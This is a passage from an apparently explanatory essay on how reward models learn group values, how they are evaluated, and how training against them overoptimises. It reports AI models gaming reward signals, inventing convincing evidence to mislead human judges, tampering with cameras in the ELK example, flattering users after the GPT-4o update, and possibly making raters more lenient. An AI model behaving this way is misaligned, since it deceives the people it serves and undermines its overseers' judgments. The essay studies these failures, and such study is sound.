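Here u₁ to u_d are the utilities of the d people affected. The weights w add up to 1 and show how much each person counts. The number p determines how the formula treats inequality. When p is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted average. As p approaches 0, it becomes a weighted product, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it depends only on the person who is worst off.

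Each decision narrows the range of p. Suppose an official who weighs two people equally chooses a policy that gives them 2 and 2 over one that gives them 4 and 1. The second policy has the higher average, so p can't be 1, and in fact it must be below 0. If she then prefers 5 and 1 to 2 and 2, p must be above about −0.35. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that if the company knows the weights, the number of comparisons needed to predict her choices grows only with the logarithm of the number of people affected. If it has to learn the weights as well, the number of comparisons grows slightly faster than the number of people.

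Pardeshi and colleagues tested the method with data from a US nonprofit that delivers donated food. An earlier project had estimated how much each of 18 donors, volunteers, staff members and recipient organisations valued sending a donation to each of hundreds of places. The researchers chose a value of p and a set of weights, simulated noisy decisions, and checked whether the method could recover p and the weights. Its estimates became more accurate as they added data and reduced the noise. The test shows that the calculation works when a policymaker uses a power mean, but not whether any real policymaker does.

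The method also needs everyone's utilities on a scale that allows comparisons between people, and ordinary choices don't provide such a scale. Adding 10 to all of a member's utilities would not change her choices between drafts, but it could change who is worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that if a rule for combining utilities has to give the same ranking for every set of utilities that fits the choices, it can only be a weighted sum. A company that wants to protect its worst-off members therefore needs information other than their choices to find out how well off they are.

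A policymaker's mistakes can also look like principles. Suppose an official kept schools closed because she overestimated the danger to vulnerable people. An analyst using the correct utilities would conclude from her decisions that she gave unusual weight to the worst off, and a system that imitated her would apply that supposed concern to decisions about housing or food.

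## Testing more than accuracy on held-out verdicts

Developers usually test a reward model by training it on some of the recorded decisions and counting how many of the rest it predicts correctly. This shows whether the model has learned something that carries over to new cases, since memorising the training decisions wouldn't help. But the held-out decisions come from the same members, who answered the same question under the same voting rule, so they have the same biases as the training decisions.

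Suppose the company holds back 1,000 rulings. In 100 of them, the panel hastily refused sound advice because the English was clumsy, although its members would approve those drafts on reflection. A model that has learned the panel's dislike of clumsy English can score 100%, while a model that predicts exactly what the members would decide on reflection scores 90%. Holding back more rulings wouldn't change which model scores higher.

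### Accurate votes and a distorted consultation

Accuracy can also hide large errors about the recorded votes themselves. On consultation platforms such as Polis and Remesh, thousands of people vote for or against one another's proposals, and nobody can read them all. In one consultation on the future of Europe, 54,421 people cast 892,273 votes on 4,366 proposals, or about 16 votes per person. Platforms therefore predict how participants would vote on the proposals they have not voted on, which is called preference inference. They then use the completed table of votes to identify groups of people with similar opinions and proposals with broad support.

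Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, tested whether the completed table still represents the group accurately. In their illustration, a method predicts 75% of the held-out votes correctly, yet one proposal's approval falls from 80% to 40%. This can happen because errors don't always cancel out. With ten people and four proposals, 75% accuracy means ten errors in forty predictions. If four of those errors turn supporters of the same proposal into opponents, its approval drops from eight people to four.

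The researchers used 14 consultations, seven from Polis, three from Remesh and four from a platform called Make. They trained on 70% of the votes, used 15% to choose settings and tested on the remaining 15%. They compared five families of methods:

- Collaborative filtering predicts a person's vote from people with similar voting records, or from proposals that attracted similar votes.
- Nearest-neighbour prediction copies the person's vote on the proposal with the most similar text.
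- Factorisation machines learn a list of numbers for each person and each proposal, and predict support when the two lists match well. A version called STUMP also uses the proposal's text.
- A graph neural network called SBGCL treats votes as positive and negative links between people and proposals.
- A language model, Qwen3-8B, reads a person's earlier votes and predicts the next one. The researchers ran it on only three consultations because it was too slow for the largest.

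They scored each method in six ways:

| Measure | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | The average of two success rates, one for votes in favour and one for votes against, so that always guessing the commoner answer scores only 50% |
| Approval rate hit ratio | The share of proposals whose approval in the completed table falls within the 95% confidence interval calculated from the real votes |
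| Consensus distortion | The largest error in any group's approval of a proposal, averaged over proposals |
| Community stability | Whether people who voted alike before the gaps were filled still form the same clusters afterwards, where 100 means identical clusters and 0 means no more overlap than chance |
| Minimum balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy for the demographic group that the method predicts worst |
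| Equalised odds ratio | How similar the method's rates of correctly and wrongly predicting support are across demographic groups |

Checking that a method is equally accurate for every group is not enough. Lequeu and colleagues describe two groups with opposite views on two proposals. A method that predicts 50% support for both proposals in both groups is equally accurate for each group, but it erases the disagreement between them.

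Balanced accuracy predicted the distortion measures poorly. It explained only 5% of the variation in the approval rate hit ratio (R² = 0.05), 13% in consensus distortion between political groups, and 14% in community stability. SBGCL had the highest balanced accuracy but ranked fifth on the hit ratio and community stability, and sixth on consensus distortion. STUMP offered the best compromise, with slightly lower accuracy and much less distortion.

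Lequeu and colleagues found no method good enough, writing that the results "fall short of acceptable standards for democratic processes". No method kept 95% of approval rates within the plausible range in any consultation. The lowest average consensus distortion was 21.7 percentage points, and the highest average community stability was 22.9 out of 100. Giving the methods more votes per person improved balanced accuracy and reduced consensus distortion, but left the hit ratio and community stability largely unchanged.

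Some of the measured distortion may come from the tests. If only a few of a group's votes on a proposal are in the test set, one wrong prediction can change the group's approval a lot. The hit ratio also relies on the assumption that the people who voted on a proposal resemble those who didn't. If they differ, a correct prediction would fail the test.

All six measures still treat recorded votes as the truth. A participant who misread a proposal and voted for it counts as a supporter. The researchers also discarded neutral votes, so nobody in the data is undecided. A method with perfect scores would preserve the pattern of recorded votes, including any votes based on misunderstandings.

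### Where benchmark labels come from

Developers also compare reward models on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions and answers with labels showing which answer should score highest. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, put together 1,865 questions. Most come with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing at random scores 25%. The researchers decided what was right differently in each of six areas:

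| Area | Questions | How the researchers obtained the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree on whether an answer was accurate |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked a constraint, such as not using the letter u |
| Maths | 183 | Majority voting among models' answers, then a check by hand |
| Safety | 450 | A language model applied written rules, then people checked its labels |
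| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers responded to an altered version of the question |
| Ties | 102 | The researchers wrote questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow" |

Malik and colleagues chose tests of correctness because they consider preferences too subjective to use as targets. In the safety questions, they were cautious about areas where users might disagree over what an assistant should do. Whether to give a dose schedule to someone who hasn't seen a doctor is one such case. A reward model could therefore get a perfect score on this benchmark without learning anything about how a divided group weighs access to information against safety.

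Several benchmarks from 2026 cover more subjective judgments, and their labels represent different things:

- Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, had AI judges score long research reports against detailed criteria. People with or studying for doctorates then removed cases where they completely disagreed with the AI.
- Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, started from what particular users had said they wanted. A language model wrote one answer to meet those wishes and another to avoid them.
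- Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench Pro*, used choices that real users of a Chinese AI assistant made between two answers.
- *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) takes the majority vote of at least three experts as the truth, and leaves items with less than 60% agreement out of its main score.

Leaving out contested items makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the cases where members' values are most likely to conflict. Labels made with AI may also favor the model that made them or closely related models. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average score, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the two AI judges that produced the labels. In Ma and colleagues' benchmark, the top scorer was Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written the answers. Both models may have scored highest simply because they are good.

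### How high a score can go

When raters disagree, no model can match all of them, so researchers often treat the rate at which raters agree as the highest meaningful score. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which the paper calls a "practical upper bound" for a model trained on their labels. Its model reached 65.68%, and the paper attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous cases.

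But a model can beat that bound without cheating. Suppose that for every pair, 80% of all possible raters prefer one answer, and the model always names it:

| Comparison | How often they match |
|---|---|
| Two raters with each other | 68% |
| The model with one rater | 80% |
| Two panels of three with each other | 81% |
| The model with the majority of a panel of three | 90% |
| The model with the majority of a panel of five | 94% |

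Two raters agree if both hold the common view or both hold the rare one, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The model always gives the common view, so it matches a rater with probability 0.8. A majority vote removes some of the rare views, so the model can match it even more often. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports the same pattern in real data. Language models generally agreed more closely with the majority label of three human coders than with the individual coders, although the texts and the models' answers were the same in both comparisons.

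A fairer way to find the limit for a group's verdicts is to split the raters into two halves and compare their majorities. *UrbanAlign* (2026) did this for judgments such as which of two places looks safer or more boring, and found that the halves agreed 83.5% of the time on average. For safety, the halves agreed 81.6% of the time, and the paper's model matched human judgments 81.8% of the time. The table shows that two panels can agree 81% of the time when the best model would match either of them 90% of the time, so this result doesn't support the paper's suggestion that the safety category is "fully solved".

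Small panels also make these limits hard to estimate, according to *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026). If five people choose between two designs by tossing coins, the larger side will still contain 69% of them on average. In *TASTE* (2026), where panels of five professional designers compared AI-generated graphics, the larger side averaged between 72% and 77%, depending on the criterion. The designers did share some taste, but treating those percentages as the strength of their agreement would greatly overestimate it. None of the nine existing AI systems tested in the paper matched the majority's choice more than 54.3% of the time.

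Agreement among raters can be used to estimate the limit on how well a model can predict their labels, but not how much it could learn about their values. Raters may disagree because they are careless or because they want different things, and they may agree because they share a prejudice.

### What benchmark scores predict

A benchmark would still be useful if high-scoring reward models reliably produced better assistants. Malik and colleagues tested this in two ways. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers, their benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks. But when the researchers used 17 reward models to train an assistant, the benchmark identified only the worst of them. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good assistants, and some with high scores did badly because they were built on a different starting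 model from the assistant's. Most of the quality tests covered skills such as maths, coding and following instructions, so even the correlation of 0.87 provides little evidence about values.

Ma and colleagues report that their benchmark for personal preferences is better than rival benchmarks at predicting the results of picking the best answer and of training. They judged those results by the same kind of personal criteria they had used to create the labelled answers, which may explain part of the advantage. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adjusts accuracy scores to weight a reward model's mistakes by how much they would harm training. The adjusted scores usually predict an assistant's performance better, but the correlation can still be weak.

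Two reward models can have almost the same scores but opposite effects on the assistants trained with them. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two that scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. An assistant trained with one kept improving, while an assistant trained with the other got much worse.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one reason why accuracy can mislead. A judge that did well on a fixed test gave nearly the same high score to every answer in each group the assistant wrote, so the assistant had little to learn from. Training with a smaller judge whose scores varied more produced the best assistant. The paper examined only eight groups of answers per judge, so this is an illustration more than a general finding.

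### Asking members again

To find out whether a model has learned values, the company needs cases where a good forecast of the panel's rulings differs from a good estimate of what its members want. It could find some by asking members to rule again on some held-back drafts, with more time and a pharmacist's note on the risks. On drafts where the ruling changes, a model of the members' values should match the second ruling, while a model that only predicts verdicts will tend to match the first. In the film experiments described earlier, people showed more bias when they were rushed, which suggests that extra time alone can change answers.

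The company should have members reconsider alone, because in a discussion the less confident might give way. It should also ask them to rule again on a random selection of drafts without any new information, because people who barely prefer one option will sometimes change their answer for no reason. If 10% of those rulings change, and 25% change on drafts with a pharmacist's note, only the 15-point difference can be credited to the note. Even then, members might have set aside something they value because the note was one-sided. Two pharmacists who disagree about the draft could each write a note, and members could say which points changed their minds.

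### Changing the voting rule

A new voting rule can change the panel's verdicts without changing what anyone values. Suppose the company used to require all five members to approve a draft and now requires only three. If the members differ only in how strict they are, the strictest member used to decide every case, and now the middle member does. A model that learned the old verdicts will keep predicting a refusal whenever the strictest member would refuse, but one that learned what each member wants could apply the new rule to its estimates and predict the new verdicts without further training.

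The company can try this on past data by recounting the stored votes under a different rule. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* similarly replaced individual coders' labels with their majority label. Agreement with the language models rose by 0.08 on average, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though no coder or model had changed its answers.

A recount assumes that members would have voted the same way under the other rule, but the jury experiments described earlier found that people vote differently when a verdict has to be unanimous. Comparing the months before and after a real rule change would include this effect, but also the effects of any new members, new kinds of draft, and whatever dissatisfaction led the company to change the rule. It would be better to assign drafts to the two rules at random during the same months, and to ask members privately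 for a judgment that doesn't count towards the result. If the private judgments are similar under both rules but the votes differ, members are probably adapting their votes to the rule.

### Scoring subgroups and strength of feeling

On the choice between replies A and B about the sleeping pill, a model that predicts the majority's verdict is right about the group's decision and the sixty members who prefer A, but wrong about the forty who prefer B. Scoring the majority and minority separately reveals this. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) cites research in which models systematically mispredicted minority raters even when they predicted the majority well. A model of values should predict both about equally well when it knows whose preference it is predicting.

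Hong and colleagues show that an overall figure can hide large differences between groups. They had AI assistants answer questions with and without a short profile of the user, and a reward model that was given the profile predicted which answer the user would prefer. Overall, it picked the personalised answer 45.2% of the time, which suggests that personalisation made the answers slightly worse. But the figure was 62.8% for users who gave a lot of feedback and 38.1% for those who gave little. The overall figure also depended on how the groups were weighted, and rose to 49.9% when every group counted equally.

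The reward model predicted these preferences, so its errors could account for part of the difference between groups. Hong and colleagues also tested the model on 800 choices by real users. Including the profile raised its accuracy from 76.9% to 81.9%, close to outside annotators' 82.7%. Most of the gain came from cases where the choice depended on the user's preferred style.

Sometimes a low score for a subgroup reflects a real disagreement about where to draw a line. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), annotators decided whether online posts were hateful or merely offensive and highlighted the words that mattered. When two annotators labeled a borderline post differently, they still highlighted substantially the same words 73.1% of the time. They had apparently noticed the same evidence but judged it by different standards. Models remained inaccurate on these posts whether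 they were trained on majority labels, the full split of labels, or each annotator's labels separately.

A separate test is needed to check whether the model captures how strongly members feel. The company could ask members how much they would mind if the assistant sent the reply they like less, then check whether the gap between the model's scores for the two replies is larger when members mind more. Nothing in a verdict predictor's training would lead it to pass, since a mild majority and a passionate one produce the same ruling. The "ties" questions in Malik and colleagues' benchmark apply a related idea to correctness. A reward model does well on them if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is bigger than any gap among the right answers. For example, when the task is to name a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" should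 get similar scores.

Members may exaggerate how strongly they feel, or use the same scale differently. Accuracy is also hard to measure in small groups. If a model predicts 20 of 25 votes correctly, its accuracy is 80%, with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. A company that checks dozens of subgroups will find that some look badly served just by chance, so it should confirm those results on new votes.

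### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The company can also test a model on drafts like the original sleeping-pill draft, which most of the three reviewers found accurate and most found safe, but two refused. A verdict predictor only has to output "refuse", while a model of the members' views should also predict who objected to what, and that correcting the factual error member 3 noticed would win her vote and get the draft passed.

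Lai and colleagues studied a related failure in reward models that write an explanation before choosing an answer. In their example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly prefers the kinder reply, but explains that it likes the bullet points. The researchers measured how often a correct choice came with an explanation that missed the real reason. The two reward models with opposite effects on training differed sharply on this measure:

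| Benchmark | Accuracy of the model that worked | Accuracy of the model that failed | Wrong reasons, model that worked | Wrong reasons, model that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Lai and colleagues then trained reward models to give the right reasons as well as the right choices. On HelpSteer3, their larger model's share of wrong reasons was 29.2%, compared with 46.9% when they rewarded only the choice. Accuracy hardly differed, at 76.3% and 75.5%.

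The "real reasons" in this study came largely from another language model, Gemini 3 Pro. On two of the benchmarks, it was shown which answer people had preferred and wrote a justification, so it may have supplied reasons that nobody had. On HelpSteer3, it summarised reviews by several people. Gemini 3 Pro also judged whether the other models' reasons matched these, though the researchers checked its judgments against human annotators. When they tested Gemini 3 Pro in the same way, it had the lowest rate of wrong reasons.

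A model's explanation may also have little to do with how it reached its choice, so the company can edit the drafts and see how the scores change instead. If the company corrects the medical error and the model's score stays the same, the error hadn't lowered it. If the score rises when the company only adds bullet points, the model is scoring the draft higher for its format. Each edit should change only one thing, because a correction that also makes the draft longer could raise the score for the wrong reason. The company should also show the edited drafts to the panel, since some members may like bullet points more than they admit.

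## Training an AI system against predicted verdicts

If the company uses its reward model only to forecast the panel's rulings, badly overrating a rare kind of draft, say one in a hundred, does little harm because the model can still be right about the other ninety-nine. But when the company trains the assistant to earn high scores, the assistant writes more of whatever the model overrates, and drafts of that kind can become the norm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model that is accurate on average over the comparisons people made can still fail as a training target, because training can concentrate on the answers whose scores are most inflated. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had come to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model in training then apologised persistently,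 and the training collapsed.

### Choosing the best of many drafts

Suppose a draft's score is its true value to the members plus an error. Across drafts, value and error are unrelated, and each follows a normal curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The assistant writes sixteen drafts and sends the one with the highest score. The winning score averages 2.5, but the winner's true value averages only 1.25, because drafts win partly by being good and partly by being lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula:

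expected value = average value + (score − average score) × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The fraction here is one-half, so the company gets half the improvement indicated by the scores. It still gains when the assistant writes more drafts, and errors of this kind can't by themselves make the true value fall.

A few very large errors can. Suppose one draft in a hundred states a dangerous dose so confidently that the model gives the draft a score of 10, although its true value is −3. The other drafts are as before.

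| Drafts per question | Winner's average value if no drafts are dangerous | Chance that a dangerous draft wins | Winner's average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 4% | 0.58 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 15% | 0.62 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 47% | −0.55 |
| 256 | 2.00 | 92% | −2.62 |

As the assistant writes more drafts, the winning draft's average score keeps rising, but its true value rises at first and then falls sharply. A test on held-out pairs would barely reveal the problem, because only 2% of random pairs include a dangerous draft.

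Large errors aren't always harmful. If the model overrated every draft by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same and selection would work perfectly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this case to argue that the harm depends on how the errors relate to the behaviour that selection favours. It also cites work showing that true quality can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

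### How far training can go before quality falls

In 2022, Gao and his co-authors at OpenAI measured the rise and fall. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores, the "gold" scores, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on most of the 100,000 pairs of answers it labelled, then used each one either to pick the best of many answers or to train a language model by reinforcement learning.

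In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the small model's score kept climbing. The researchers related the gold score to the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the starting point. For picking the best of n answers, they found that

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. The gold score therefore peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole improvement is gone. For reinforcement learning, the logarithm of d replaces the d inside the brackets. The researchers chose the first formula after seeing selections from up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on selections from up to 60,000.

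Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly did better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, so overoptimization occurs even without a separate reward model.

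Newer work has tied the safe distance to the amount of data. The three researchers behind the sign estimator, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, further drift brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would roughly double the useful drift and raise the best achievable improvement by about 40%, for 500 times the data.

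The researchers tested how peak quality depends on data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller reward models. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality and log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but the returns clearly diminish quickly. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers and didn't train a language model by reinforcement learning, so their rule for choosing K still needs to be tested in ordinary training.

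When training goes too far, quality can level off rather than collapse. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models by reinforcement learning with a standard penalty for drifting. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the improvement in the reward model's score had no matching improvement in the gold score. The gold score mostly levelled off, so a developer watching only the reward model's score would have seen steady progress after the answers had stopped improving.

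Wang and colleagues also compared two reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, that each predicted 79.8% of held-out preferences correctly. They asked the trained language models ordinary factual questions, and questions about studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist:

| Language model | Reward model | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about things that don't exist |
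|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | None yet | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to answers with confident detail, and the Llama one to answers that looked diligent, such as explanations of how to look something up. The second kind of training made the models invent less, mainly by stopping them from answering. The Llama model trained with the Llama reward model answered 2% of the factual questions correctly, down from 35%.

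### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can also train an assistant poorly even if it ranks every answer correctly. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely when it scores above the average for the answers the assistant currently writes. The assistant therefore learns little if the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the assistant's usual drafts, as the rubric judge described earlier does. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't help much when the model gives widely different scores to drafts the assistant almost never writes, because those differences grow too.

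Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that low variance among the scores of likely answers makes training slow, however accurate the reward model is. They then trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model as the gold standard. They normalised the scores so that the variances were comparable:

| Source of the scores | Variance | Accuracy on the language model's own answers | Accuracy on answers from an existing dataset |
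|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the language model's own answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Reward model trained on the existing dataset | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold scores, squeezed together in the same order | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold scores | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed scores improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Early in training, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than the gold scores. After one pass through the data, the variance of the scores correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true quality, while average accuracy correlated at −0.40. The negative sign is largely due to the choice of reward models, which included one built to be accurate but to improve quality slowly.

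Accuracy matters more as training continues. In longer runs with an imperfect reward model, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Accuracy also matters most if the company only picks the best of several drafts, because a perfect ranking always puts the best one first. Variance depends on the assistant as well as the reward model, so a reward model that works well for training one assistant may be useless for another.

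### When the members themselves are wrong

In the experiments so far, training goes wrong because the reward model mispredicts the judge. Training can also go wrong when the reward model correctly predicts that the group's members would approve a bad answer, and a more accurate reward model doesn't help in that case.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this failure in two tasks with known answers. In the first, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the story, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers compared people's judgments of answers the models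 gave before and after reinforcement learning. For the story task, they used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on general chatbot preferences. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests.

| | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
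| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, people approved between 6 and 14 percentage points more answers, but the models were correct barely more often. On the stories, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, they wrote programs that were hard to read and passed the few tests people thought to try. The programming reward correlated with people's judgments almost as well as one person's judgments did with another's (0.59 compared with 0.63), yet optimising it still made people's judgments worse.

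Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious flaws in the set-up. Their ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the code cut the stories so short that the language model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model didn't see the story at all. Neither model could learn to favour correct answers, so the training could only reward plausible arguments.

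When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer language model, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they gave the newer model the truncated stories, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or its prompts may explain part of the change. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming models, although they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

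Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human judges often lack the time to check everything. That is a fair description of many rating jobs, but the paper hadn't mentioned it. The error rates in the table still show that people can become worse at judging a model trained for their approval. They are weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect when both the model and its judge have access to the correct answer.

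### What is true and what the members would believe

To keep raters from being misled, a company might train the assistant to answer questions about its own drafts, such as "Is this schedule safe?" But if people supply the answers treated as correct in training, the assistant could learn to report either whether the schedule is safe or whether those people would think it is.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this problem with an AI system that predicts what cameras will show. The system can look for actions that lead to good-looking footage, and some of those actions tamper with the cameras. It may then contain information that the cameras are wrong, while everything a person can see looks fine. The researchers want to train a "reporter", a component that answers questions using the system's internal information.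 A reporter that translates this information honestly would answer that the cameras are wrong, while one that simulates a human viewer would answer that all is well.

Training may not tell these reporters apart. Take three kinds of sleeping-pill schedule:

| Schedule | Is it safe? | Would the panel think it safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly cautious | Yes | Yes |
| Plainly dangerous | No | No |
| Dangerous because of a drug interaction the panel doesn't know about | No | Yes |

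If the training data contain only the first two kinds, both reporters get every question right. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that even an error-free list of answers gives the system no reason to tell the truth rather than tell people what they believe. If the panel also labels some schedules of the third kind, the data will favour the simulator, since it reproduces the panel's mistakes, and adding more labels from the same panel will strengthen that bias.

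The company could ask a specialist to label the interactions it knows about, but the same problem would remain for dangers the specialist can't recognise. Other proposals try to penalise the simulator directly. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses one that rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state. A simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible, then answering as if it were real.

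Wen and colleagues tried to detect a model's wrong answers from its internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but was hardly better than guessing on their own model. The second result isn't decisive, because the method can't detect a wrong answer if nothing in the model's internal activity marks it as wrong.

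### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI met a version of these problems in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

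The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The new signal was reasonable, because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. But a user can sincerely enjoy flattery and click thumbs-up, and a model that predicts this verdict correctly has not predicted what would help the user.

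OpenAI's offline evaluations were positive, and so were its A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on real users. Some expert testers said the model seemed "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway. According to the news report *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its 'sychophant-y' ChatGPT update*, the company later admitted that it should have paid closer attention to the testers, that its offline evaluations weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, and that its A/B tests lacked the right signals.

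In Wang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, sycophancy didn't increase during training. Both reward models gave an answer about the same score whether or not it followed a user's mistaken suggestion, so agreeing more didn't raise the language models' scores. This suggests that a fault that doesn't affect the score is less likely to become more common than one that raises the score.

### When the assistant changes its judges

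The company's panel may also change because of what it reads. OpenAI said in its first statement about GPT-4o that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves over time. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), reproduces part of the statement.

Suppose 40% of the members would pass a dose schedule that doesn't mention a doctor. After months of reading confident schedules from the assistant, 60% would. If the company retrains its reward model on the new rulings, the model's forecasts will be accurate, and the assistant will write more of these schedules. The members may have learned that the schedules are safe, or they may have stopped noticing what used to worry them, and the new rulings would be the same in either case.

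How the company trains the assistant affects whether any shift toward leniency in the panel is an accident. If the company rewards the assistant only for the immediate ruling, the assistant gains nothing by making the panel more lenient next month, though its drafts may have that effect. If the company instead rewards total approval over a year, the assistant can raise its score by making the members easier to please.

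The company could detect a change by mixing a few old drafts into each month's work and checking whether members still rule on them as they used to. It could also keep a second group of members who review only drafts written by people. If only the first group becomes more lenient, the assistant's drafts are the likely cause. The members would still have to say whether they endorse the change.

### Limits on drift, fresh labels and help for raters

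Developers usually limit drift by subtracting a penalty, λ times the KL divergence, from the average score. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the total to 1, so a weak penalty can magnify small errors in the scores. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the danger with a model that gives two reasonable answers 49% of the time each and a rare, poor answer 2% of the time. If the reward model scores these at, say, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, the penalty determines how common the poor answer becomes:

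| λ | Share of poor answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 42% |
| 0.05 | 94% |

A strong penalty keeps the poor answer rare, but it also prevents the better of the two reasonable answers from replacing the other. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early and gave no higher gold score at a given distance from the starting model. Staying close to that model can also lock in a bad ranking, as in the example from Gölz and colleagues where a niche answer beats a passable one.

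Collecting fresh labels addresses the cause more directly. The company lets the assistant change a little, asks the panel to judge its new drafts, retrains the reward model and repeats. If the assistant has begun to exploit confident wording, the new comparisons will contain many confident drafts, and members can mark down the bad ones. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into k rounds would add β × d × log k to the final gold score, if each round behaved like the first. That assumption is generous, since *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation, but with smaller gains each time.

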